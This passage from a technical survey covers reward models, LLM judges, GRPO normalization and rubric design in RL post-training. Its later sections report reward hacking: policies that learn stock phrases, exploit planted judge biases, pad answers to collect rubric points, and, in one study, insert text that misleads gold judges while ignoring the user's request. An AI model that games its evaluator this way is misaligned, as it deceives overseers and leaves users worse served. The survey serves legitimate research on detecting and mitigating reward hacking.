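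A wide spread in a reward model's scores doesn't guarantee a large gain in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance on all six policies, and training against it raised its own score the most every time. But it also had the lowest on-policy accuracy, at 64% to 68%. On Pythia-2.8B, its own score rose by 0.583, about twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's, while true reward rose by only 0.094, less than with any of the other three reward models.

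### Spread without direction

A grader that marks answers right or wrong makes the difference between speed and direction easy to see. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes such a grader by a single number,

J = 1 − (share of right answers it fails) − (share of wrong answers it passes),

which is also the average score of right answers minus the average score of wrong ones. If J is positive, training makes right answers more common, and a larger J makes it faster. If J is zero, the expected update is zero, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right.

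| Right answers failed | Wrong answers passed | Reward variance | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.25 | −0.2 |

All three graders have the same reward variance, the highest possible for scores of 0 and 1. But the second is no better than a coin flip, and the third trains the policy in the wrong direction.

Bias can widen the spread in the same way. Suppose a judge's score has a component that follows true quality, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unrelated component that follows length, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Removing the length component would cut the reward variance from 0.10 to 0.01. For a tabular policy with equally likely answers, the first-order gain in true quality depends only on the covariance between score and quality, so it would not change. Training with the biased judge therefore moves the policy ten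 times as far, measured by KL divergence, for the same gain. This may help explain why Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate judges usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

Spread can also come from something the developer does want but that the policy will soon learn. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) studies rewards that require both the right format and the right answer. If a share f of answers has the right format and an independent share c is correct, then the share of reward variance that reflects correctness within correctly formatted answers is

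(1 − c) / (1 − f · c).

With c = 60%, that share is 57% when half the answers have the right format and 93% when 95% do. Early in training, the model may therefore learn only the format from a large part of the variance.

Random errors in the scores do a different kind of damage. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that noise with an average of zero leaves the expected REINFORCE gradient unchanged and only makes its estimate less precise. How much this matters depends on the spread of the scores, as in the *RAGEN-2* bound mentioned earlier. With G sampled answers to a prompt, the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient estimate is at most

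√G · (standard deviation of the reward) / (standard deviation of the noise).

With a reward spread of 0.1 and noise of 0.5, the ratio is at most 0.57 for eight answers, and this upper limit doesn't reach 1 until there are 25 answers.

*p1* (2026) found a similar pattern when optimizing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) instead of its weights. It split the variance in reward into a part due to the choice of system prompt and a part due to random differences between responses. Across ten problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the improvement in reward rose roughly linearly with the part due to the system prompt, so variance was useful to the extent that it came from something the optimizer could change.

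Other studies of reinforcement learning also find that accuracy alone is a poor guide to policy performance, but for reasons other than low spread. In *R-Align* (2026), the label accuracy of judges that write out their reasoning had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, while a measure that takes account of whether the reasoning is sound had a correlation of 0.95. However, the judges' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to show much about how well accuracy predicts performance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that a better RewardBench score didn't always give a better policy. Its developers considered a reward model's vulnerability to hacking more decisive. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers,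 while length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

### Getting more useful spread

Razin and colleagues tried to remedy low variance by multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1, but saw no change in the overall pattern in preliminary experiments. This would work if the gradients were exact. They suggest that with few samples the gradient estimate may be mostly noise, which multiplying the scores also enlarges. Sampling more answers per prompt would reduce the noise.

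It may also help to train reward models to leave wider margins between good and bad answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) does this with an extra label that marks which of two preferences is stronger. The reward model then has to leave a wider margin between the answers in the stronger pair than between those in the weaker one. The margins therefore reflect people's judgments, whereas a fixed margin would push all pairs equally far apart. But wider margins on the training pairs help only if they carry over to the policy's own answers, which may be much more alike.

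The way a developer builds the pairs also affects the gaps. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses reward models trained on pairs in which the chosen answer is the best of N samples. The learned gap between two answers grows linearly with N, and it grows faster when the sampling model often gives answers that rank between them. The effect of N is mostly a change of scale, so normalizing the scores would remove most of it. The effect of the sampling model is more useful, because the developer can choose that model, or filter its answers, to widen the gaps that matter for the policy.

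*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) keeps training the reward model during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it divides the policy's new answers into those that score above and below an estimate of the average score, then trains the reward model to separate the two groups. This increases the spread in scores among answers to the same prompt, which the policy gradient depends on. However, the labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it scores a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one, this training would tend to widen that gap too.

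Developers who use an LLM judge can change how its verdicts become rewards. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from comparisons with answers from a reference policy, so that a much better answer wins more comparisons and gets a clearly higher reward. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a judge check each criterion of a rubric separately and gives partial credit, so two answers that would both fail an all-or-nothing test can receive different scores.

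Adding up the scores on a rubric's criteria can also reduce the spread. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured an average reward variance of 0.10 for the total score, compared with 0.20 for some groups of criteria, such as instruction following. It treats the lower variance as a loss of signal and proposes training without combining the groups into one total. The variances alone don't show that this helps. If overall quality is the average of two unrelated groups of criteria, each with a variance of 0.20, the average has a variance of only 0.10. But the average and each group have the same covariance with overall quality, 0.10, so in the tabular model the first step improves overall quality equally whether the developer trains on the average or on one group.

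A developer can also keep the same judge and choose prompts on which it gives the policy's answers different scores. With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so a prompt the policy solves half the time has a variance of 0.25 and one it solves 95% of the time has less than 0.05. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) cites earlier methods that drop prompts with very high or low success rates, or sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. It extends the idea to rubric scores by adapting prompts to the current policy. Choosing prompts by measured variance can also favor those on which the judge's scores are noisy or biased, because these have high variance too. Before giving high-variance prompts more weight, the developer should compare the judge's scores on a sample of them with human labels or verified correctness.

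## Ties, coarse scores and group normalization

GRPO seems to solve the problem of low reward variance, because it rescales the scores on every prompt to the same spread. The policy writes a group of G answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores them. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Unless all the scores are equal, the squared advantages always add up to G. A group scored between 0.70 and 0.73 therefore gets advantages as large as a group scored between 0 and 1.

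Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges scoring errors along with real differences. When all the scores in a group are identical, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the software sets the advantages to zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

### Eight answers, three scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the example of eight answers that score 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so the advantages are

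- (0.8 − 0.675) / 0.263 = +0.47 for each of the six,
- (0.6 − 0.675) / 0.263 = −0.28 for the seventh,
- (0 − 0.675) / 0.263 = −2.56 for the last.

Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which makes all of these about 6% smaller.

The worst answer accounts for 82% of the sum of squared advantages. The policy learns to avoid answers like that one, but GRPO encourages the top six equally, even if one is excellent and the other five are only adequate. The tie rate is 54%, since 15 of the 28 pairs have equal scores.

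An answer's advantage also depends on the rest of its group. If the answer that scored 0 had scored 0.8 instead, the advantage of the 0.6 answer would drop from −0.28 to −2.65. When seven scores are equal and one is lower, the seven equal answers each get +0.38 and the lower one gets −2.65, however small the gap. A score of 0.79 among seven scores of 0.80 gets the same advantage as a score of 0 would.

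That is a problem if the gap is only noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that an LLM judge can score the same answer differently when only its presentation changes, and that such errors can flip the sign of an advantage. For example, an answer in a group of eight might have a true quality one standard deviation above the group's average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its advantage has the right sign 98% of the time when the errors are half as large as the true spread, 86% when they are equally large, and 70% when they are twice as large.

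### True/false verdicts and ratings in training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer scores lead to better policies. Each question in their medical and scientific datasets has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge checks one criterion at a time, and the reward is the weighted sum of the results divided by the total of the positive weights. In one version the judge marks each criterion true or false, and in the other it rates from 0 to 10 how well the response meets it. With ten equally weighted criteria, the reward can take 11 values in the first version and 101 in the second.

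The experiment used GRPO to train two small policies, with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell in the table gives the average score with ratings minus the average score with true/false verdicts, followed by the larger of the two standard deviations across repeated runs.

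| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.001, 0.007 | −0.011, 0.014 | +0.029, 0.071 | +0.031, 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.006, 0.014 | +0.005, 0.006 | +0.019, 0.028 | +0.015, 0.006 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.008, 0.008 | +0.002, 0.008 | −0.003, 0.013 | −0.011, 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.008, 0.004 | +0.005, 0.005 | +0.032, 0.014 | −0.002, 0.011 |

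Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B, but in 11 of the 16 the difference is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. If the two formats were equally good, one would win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons by chance fairly often. The evidence is stronger for GPT-OSS-20B, where three of the seven gains are about twice the standard deviation or more. In a check with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better on three of four test sets, by at most 0.024.

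Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to fewer ties. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of answer pairs tied, and all eight answers got the same reward in 3% to 8% of groups, a share they call the uniformity rate. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate in seven.

Better judgment doesn't explain the gains. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings, measured against three larger models, yet policies trained on the ratings were usually better. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% right, while true/false verdicts get no partial credit.

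Other results from the same study suggest that ties matter less than this comparison implies. The standard prompt asked the judge to explain its verdict before giving it. When Qwen2.5-3B explained its verdict afterwards instead, the tie rate rose by 1 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations, but the trained policies scored higher in all eight comparisons. Removing GPT-OSS-20B's explanations raised the tie rate from 35% to 69% and left 39% of groups uniform, but the policy did no worse on either medical test. These tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run. One reason ties did little harm may be that a uniform group wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction.

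Judging all the criteria in one call takes much less compute, but it raised the tie rate in seven of the eight combinations and the uniformity rate in all eight. It gave better policies in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The effect on ties was small when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge but large when Qwen2.5-3B judged answers to scientific questions. In that setting, the tie rate for the Qwen3-1.7B policy rose from 26% to 64%, a third of the groups were uniform, and the policy's scores fell by 0.011 on ResearchQA and 0.022 on RaR-Science. Some of that drop may come from worse judgment, because Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met when it judged them together, especially those early in the list.

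The study also used judges without any training. Best-of-n selection beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points (out of 100) with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. One round of revision with a judge's feedback helped in all eight settings. Beam search, in which the judge picks the most promising partial answers, helped in most settings but made Llama-3.1-8B worse on scientific questions.

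### A judge that gives everything full marks

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, analyze a judge that gives every answer in a group the same score. Their method, TraceLift, trains a planner to write reasoning for a second model, the executor, which stays fixed and produces the final answer. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

½ · (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + ½ · (judge's score) · (uplift),

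where uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without any. Let qᵢ be the success rate with reasoning i and q₀ the rate without reasoning. If the judge always gives the score c, the expected reward is

½(1 + c) · qᵢ − ½c · q₀.

The second term is the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor ½(1 + c) multiplies both the deviations and the standard deviation, so it cancels in the division. Whether c is 1 or 0.2, GRPO is left with the same differences in qᵢ that it would have had without a judge.

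Something close to this happened when Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. It gave the highest possible score to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning. Planners trained with it averaged 51.5% on four programming benchmarks, and those trained on correctness alone averaged 52.3%. The average was 54.9% for planners trained with a reward model that had learned to separate good reasoning from deliberately flawed versions for the same problem. As the lemma predicts, the first two averages are nearly equal. The third may be higher partly because the trained reward model is better in ways other than the spread of its scores.

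A nearly constant judge can be worse than a constant one. Suppose the reward is the average of correctness and the judge's score, and all eight answers are correct. If the judge gives seven of them 1.0 and one 0.9, the lower score determines the whole update, and the answer that received it gets an advantage of −2.65 after group normalization.

### Getting finer scores

The way to break ties that takes the least compute is to replace the judge's rating with the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. This requires the judge's token probabilities but no extra calls. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where they train policies with GRPO on ratings from 0 to 9. However, averages almost never tie exactly, so eight equally good answers with averages between 7.98 and 8.02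 get full-size advantages, whereas eight ratings of 8 would have produced no update. Averaging therefore helps only if the small differences reflect real differences in quality. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average ratings were 72% accurate on tied pairs, which suggests that they often do.

A more detailed rubric also reduces ties, but it takes more calls if the judge checks each criterion separately. Ten criteria and eight answers require 80 calls per prompt, compared with eight if the judge scores each answer in one call. Weighting the criteria unequally makes scores finer without adding calls. Ten true/false criteria of equal weight allow only 11 possible totals, while unequal weights can allow up to 1,024.

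Another option is to compare the answers in a group with each other and use each answer's share of wins as its reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training this way took about six times as long as with separate ratings, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

If the judge has to pick a winner in each of the 28 pairs, the eight answers can't all have the same number of wins, even if they are equally good, because the average is 3.5 and no answer can win half a comparison. If the verdicts are consistent with a single ranking, the advantages run in equal steps from +1.53 to −1.53, whether the answers differ greatly in quality or hardly at all.

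### Skipping uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a system for training models on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. It introduced *dynamic sampling*, which discards every prompt whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Such uniform groups become more common as the policy improves. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time produces a uniform group of 16 about 44% of the time, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so about 85% of the time. If these groups stay in the batch, fewer prompts contribute to the gradient, which makes it noisier.

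Adding dynamic sampling, the last of several changes, raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any. The gain might have been different if the changes had come in another order.

The cost is extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many answers a policy with success rate p must write, on average, before it has at least one right and one wrong:

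1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1.

That is 3 answers at p = 50%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Published training curves can leave out this extra sampling because they usually count only updates. *DAPO* argues that it doesn't necessarily slow training, since a few very long answers often determine how long each round takes.

Later work is less favorable to dynamic sampling. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which training with dynamic sampling did worse than training without it. The paper's explanation is that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct answers to a prompt, but this doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops whole groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts dynamic sampling increases the average absolute advantage much more for wrong answers than for right ones. With groups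 of eight and a 10% success rate, it multiplies the average by about 1.9 for wrong answers and 1.0 for right ones. This is because a right answer to a hard prompt is almost always in a mixed group anyway, while a wrong one is often in a group that the rule discards. The advantages within each remaining group don't change, so the theorem describes only the average over all answers.

Dynamic sampling is less useful with graded scores. It would discard a group of eight scores of 0.80, which does no harm, but keep a group with seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.79, which may produce a full-size update from noise. To avoid such updates, a developer would have to skip groups whose standard deviation is below the judge's typical error, not just those where it is exactly zero.

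*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* mentions comparing each score with a fixed value instead of the group's mean, as an alternative to skipping. A group of eight right answers then still produces an update. This works if the zero point has a meaning, as it does for correctness, but preference data don't determine a reward model's zero point.

### Leaving out the division

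*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed removing the standard deviation from the formula, so that an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean. The concern was the balance between prompts rather than noise, since dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO, also removes a division by the length of the answer. In the original test, it kept reasoning performance about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. That test removed both divisions together, so it doesn't show the effect of removing the standard deviation alone.

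Later tests with mathematics or puzzle problems mostly found small effects:

- *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, normalizing over a minibatch and not normalizing, and found no significant difference.
- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Dr. GRPO was ahead by 0.003 and 0.018 in two runs, about as much as the runs differed from each other.
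- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Removing the division raised average accuracy from 0.60 to 0.85 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.84 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation should have small effects when answers are scored only as right or wrong. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5. Li and colleagues calculate that the division therefore changes the relative weight of prompts by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional scores have no such limit, as the earlier example of one vote out of 40 shows.

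The clearest benefit of removing the division comes from the Llama-3.1-8B experiment described earlier, which used a reward model with continuous scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* repeated that comparison with two other rewards, which multiplied the reward model's score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the rest of its group. With these rewards, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 percentage points, similar to the 3.8 points with the reward model's score alone.

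Removing the division also makes the advantages smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they shrink by a factor of nearly 3 when one answer in a group of 8 is right, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. A developer who removes the division but keeps the same learning rate may therefore be testing smaller steps as well as a different weighting of prompts.

A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found this combination more robust than using the group's own standard deviation. *TRiMS* (2026) adopted it because groups with a single right answer were making training unstable. If a group's standard deviation is a tenth of the batch's, its squared advantages add up to only 1% of their total under GRPO. Li and colleagues found that training with their fractional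 reward kept improving with a batch-level scale. But this scale can't correct for a judge that compresses its scores on only some kinds of prompt.

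## When training moves the policy beyond what the judge knows

Normalization changes how strongly a policy responds to a judge's scores, but it can't correct wrong scores. In online training, each update makes the answers that the judge overrates more common.

In the earlier example of a confident closing phrase, suppose 1% of the policy's answers contain the phrase and the judge gives each of them one extra point for it. The optimal policy under a drift penalty of strength β weights each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), so the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of exp(1/β) if those answers don't otherwise differ. With β = 0.2 that factor is 148, which raises the phrase's share of answers from 1% to 60%, whereas best-of-4 could raise it to 4% at most.

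Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues saw much the same thing in real training in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. Almost no replies began with "Okay" at the start of training, but about 60% did after 200 steps. In a second run, on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is a fault in a single answer, so a test set of single answers would hardly detect it. The reward models' scores rose throughout, but results on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing.

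How soon a policy finds a flaw in its judge depends on how often the policy's own answers trigger that flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in an LLM judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a certain feature, such as self-praise. The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Once exploitation started, the feature usually became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps.

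Exploitation started late when the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. In the two slowest cases, the odds of the feature in a good answer were little more than half its odds in a bad one. Where the odds were about equal, exploitation began by step 116. This is probably because early training makes good answers more common, along with their incidental features. The other two runs showed no exploitation, which Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute to the features being too rare for the policy to find in time. A short run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no flaw.

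### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which of a judge's errors do the most damage at the optimum. They assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the judge's scores are too. The judge can then put answers in the wrong order, but it can't compress or stretch the scale. If Q(u) is the true quality of the answers that score u, the optimal policy has

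average true quality = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

The formula for best-of-n has the same form, with n·uⁿ⁻¹ as the weight. With β = 0.2, an answer at the top of the scale gets 148 times the weight of one at the bottom. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on β, not on the judge's errors. At β = 0.2 it is 0.65, about the same as for best-of-4, and at β = 0.01 it is 3.6, about the same as for best-of-100.

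The table applies the formula to four judges. One is perfect, one reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, one reverses the best half, and one ranks the top tenth correctly but reverses everything below it. The starting policy has an average quality of 0.50.

| β | Share of answers from the judge's top tenth | Perfect | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Only top tenth right |
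|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The two judges with a reversed half both order 75% of pairs correctly. At β = 1, the policies trained with them score almost equally well. As the penalty weakens, one policy approaches a perfect score, while the other peaks at about 0.63 and then loses nearly all of its gain. The judge in the last column orders only 19% of pairs correctly, but the policy trained with it still ends at 0.99.

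The even-spread assumption gives every judge the same reward variance, so the theory doesn't cover judges that differ in spread. It also describes only where training ends, not how long it takes. For these reasons, the theory need not conflict with the finding that training needs spread in the scores.

The two results apply to different stages of training. At the start, only a tenth of the policy's answers fall in the judge's top tenth, so progress depends on telling ordinary answers apart. The judge in the last column ranks ordinary answers wrongly, and training against it at β = 1 or 0.2 makes the policy slightly worse. By β = 0.05, 86% of the answers come from the top tenth, so progress depends on how the judge ranks the answers within it.

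Scores need to vary at that stage too, but among very good answers. If the starting policy meets between three and seven of a rubric's ten criteria, its scores vary a lot. Once it meets all ten every time, every answer scores 1 and training stops improving the policy, even if some answers are much better than others. A developer who measured reward variance only at the start would not predict this.

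### Rubrics written from better answers

One remedy is to teach the judge about excellent answers. The starting policy rarely writes any, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from each prompt alone, then compared a pair of answers to the prompt and added criteria that distinguished them. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pairs from a range of top models.

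They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each kind of rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared the resulting policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers written by Qwen3-8B and on pairs of weak answers written by the untrained policy. Ties count as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers |
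|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The good pair gave slightly higher accuracy on weak answers, but the great pair gave higher accuracy on strong ones and produced the better policy in all three areas. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could inflate the gains. But scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, from 0.300 with the prompt-only rubric to 0.351 with diverse pairs.

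The experiment doesn't fully separate ranking from spread. Accuracy below 50% on strong answers suggests that many tied, so the extra criteria may have helped partly by breaking ties. Better rubrics also only postponed overoptimization. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the prompt-only rubrics or on a single pair peaked early and declined fast, while those trained on diverse pairs didn't decline until late in the run.

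### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues show that testing a judge on a fixed set of answers, as a developer normally would before using it, can reveal little. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of various sizes to reproduce its ratings. Some judges gave a rating immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples, using a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They then used the judges to train small policies for up to 1,200 steps.

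| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Declined |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Declined |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Declined |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, trained on the gold judge's full-length reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
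| 8B, trained on the gold judge's full-length reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Three judges with agreement of about 86 led to three different outcomes, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those the policies exploited. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges mostly reached the maximum rating from their own judge while their ratings from the gold judge kept falling. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

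Training with a reasoning judge can raise a policy's gold score by teaching it to mislead the gold judge. With the 4B reasoning judge, the gold score of a Llama-3.1-8B policy rose slowly for most of the run and then sharply. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 of its answers and found the same manipulation throughout. The answers didn't do what the user had asked, but they contained text that misled the judge about their quality. This text still misled the gold judge after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. It also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with the baseline model.

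One possible explanation is that the small judges picked up the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool one could fool both. That would fit the third row, where the judge had never seen the gold judge's reasoning and the policies fooled only the judge that trained them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Either way, after this much training a rising gold score doesn't prove that quality is rising, so someone has to read the answers to check.

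### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies exploit both the judge that applies the rubric and the rubric itself, although rubrics seem harder to exploit than a single overall rating because each criterion is explicit.

To study the judge, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B checking the criteria. A panel of three frontier models checked the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

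Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed only about 10% of medical criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited during training, 39% were wrongly credited at the first check, and this share grew to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made more mistakes of each kind as training went on, but the kinds barely changed. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or were only roughly on topic.

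A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

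*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how developers add up the criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer can miss the decision that matters most and make up the points with easy extras. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

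Training under those incentives raised Qwen3-4B's coverage of detailed medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria, which check whether the answer gets the main decision right. Its answers became four times as long. In one case, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it is met. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, each met 90% of the time, and one key decision that the policy gets right 20% of the time. If the reward is the average of the three, raising any one success rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If all three must be met and they are independent, the same increase adds 0.018 for an easy criterion and 0.081 for the key decision.

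| Medical reward | Main decision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none of it. ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds a condition under which the group fails outright, which helped a little more. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as strict scoring (36.3), and so did having the judge read the whole list and give one score. In all of these scoring methods, no criterion earns points by itself.

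They all still leave the policy far below its starting point on the main decision. ProRubric still adds up points from different groups of criteria, so the policy can keep collecting them by writing more. Putting every criterion into one group prevents this but reduces the spread of rewards. In about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer then received the same reward. The method also did slightly worse than a weighted sum on ResearchQA, whose questions call for broad coverage.

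### Changing the reward during training

A policy can exploit a fixed reward more easily than one that keeps changing. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps its advantage.

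In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Without dropout, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
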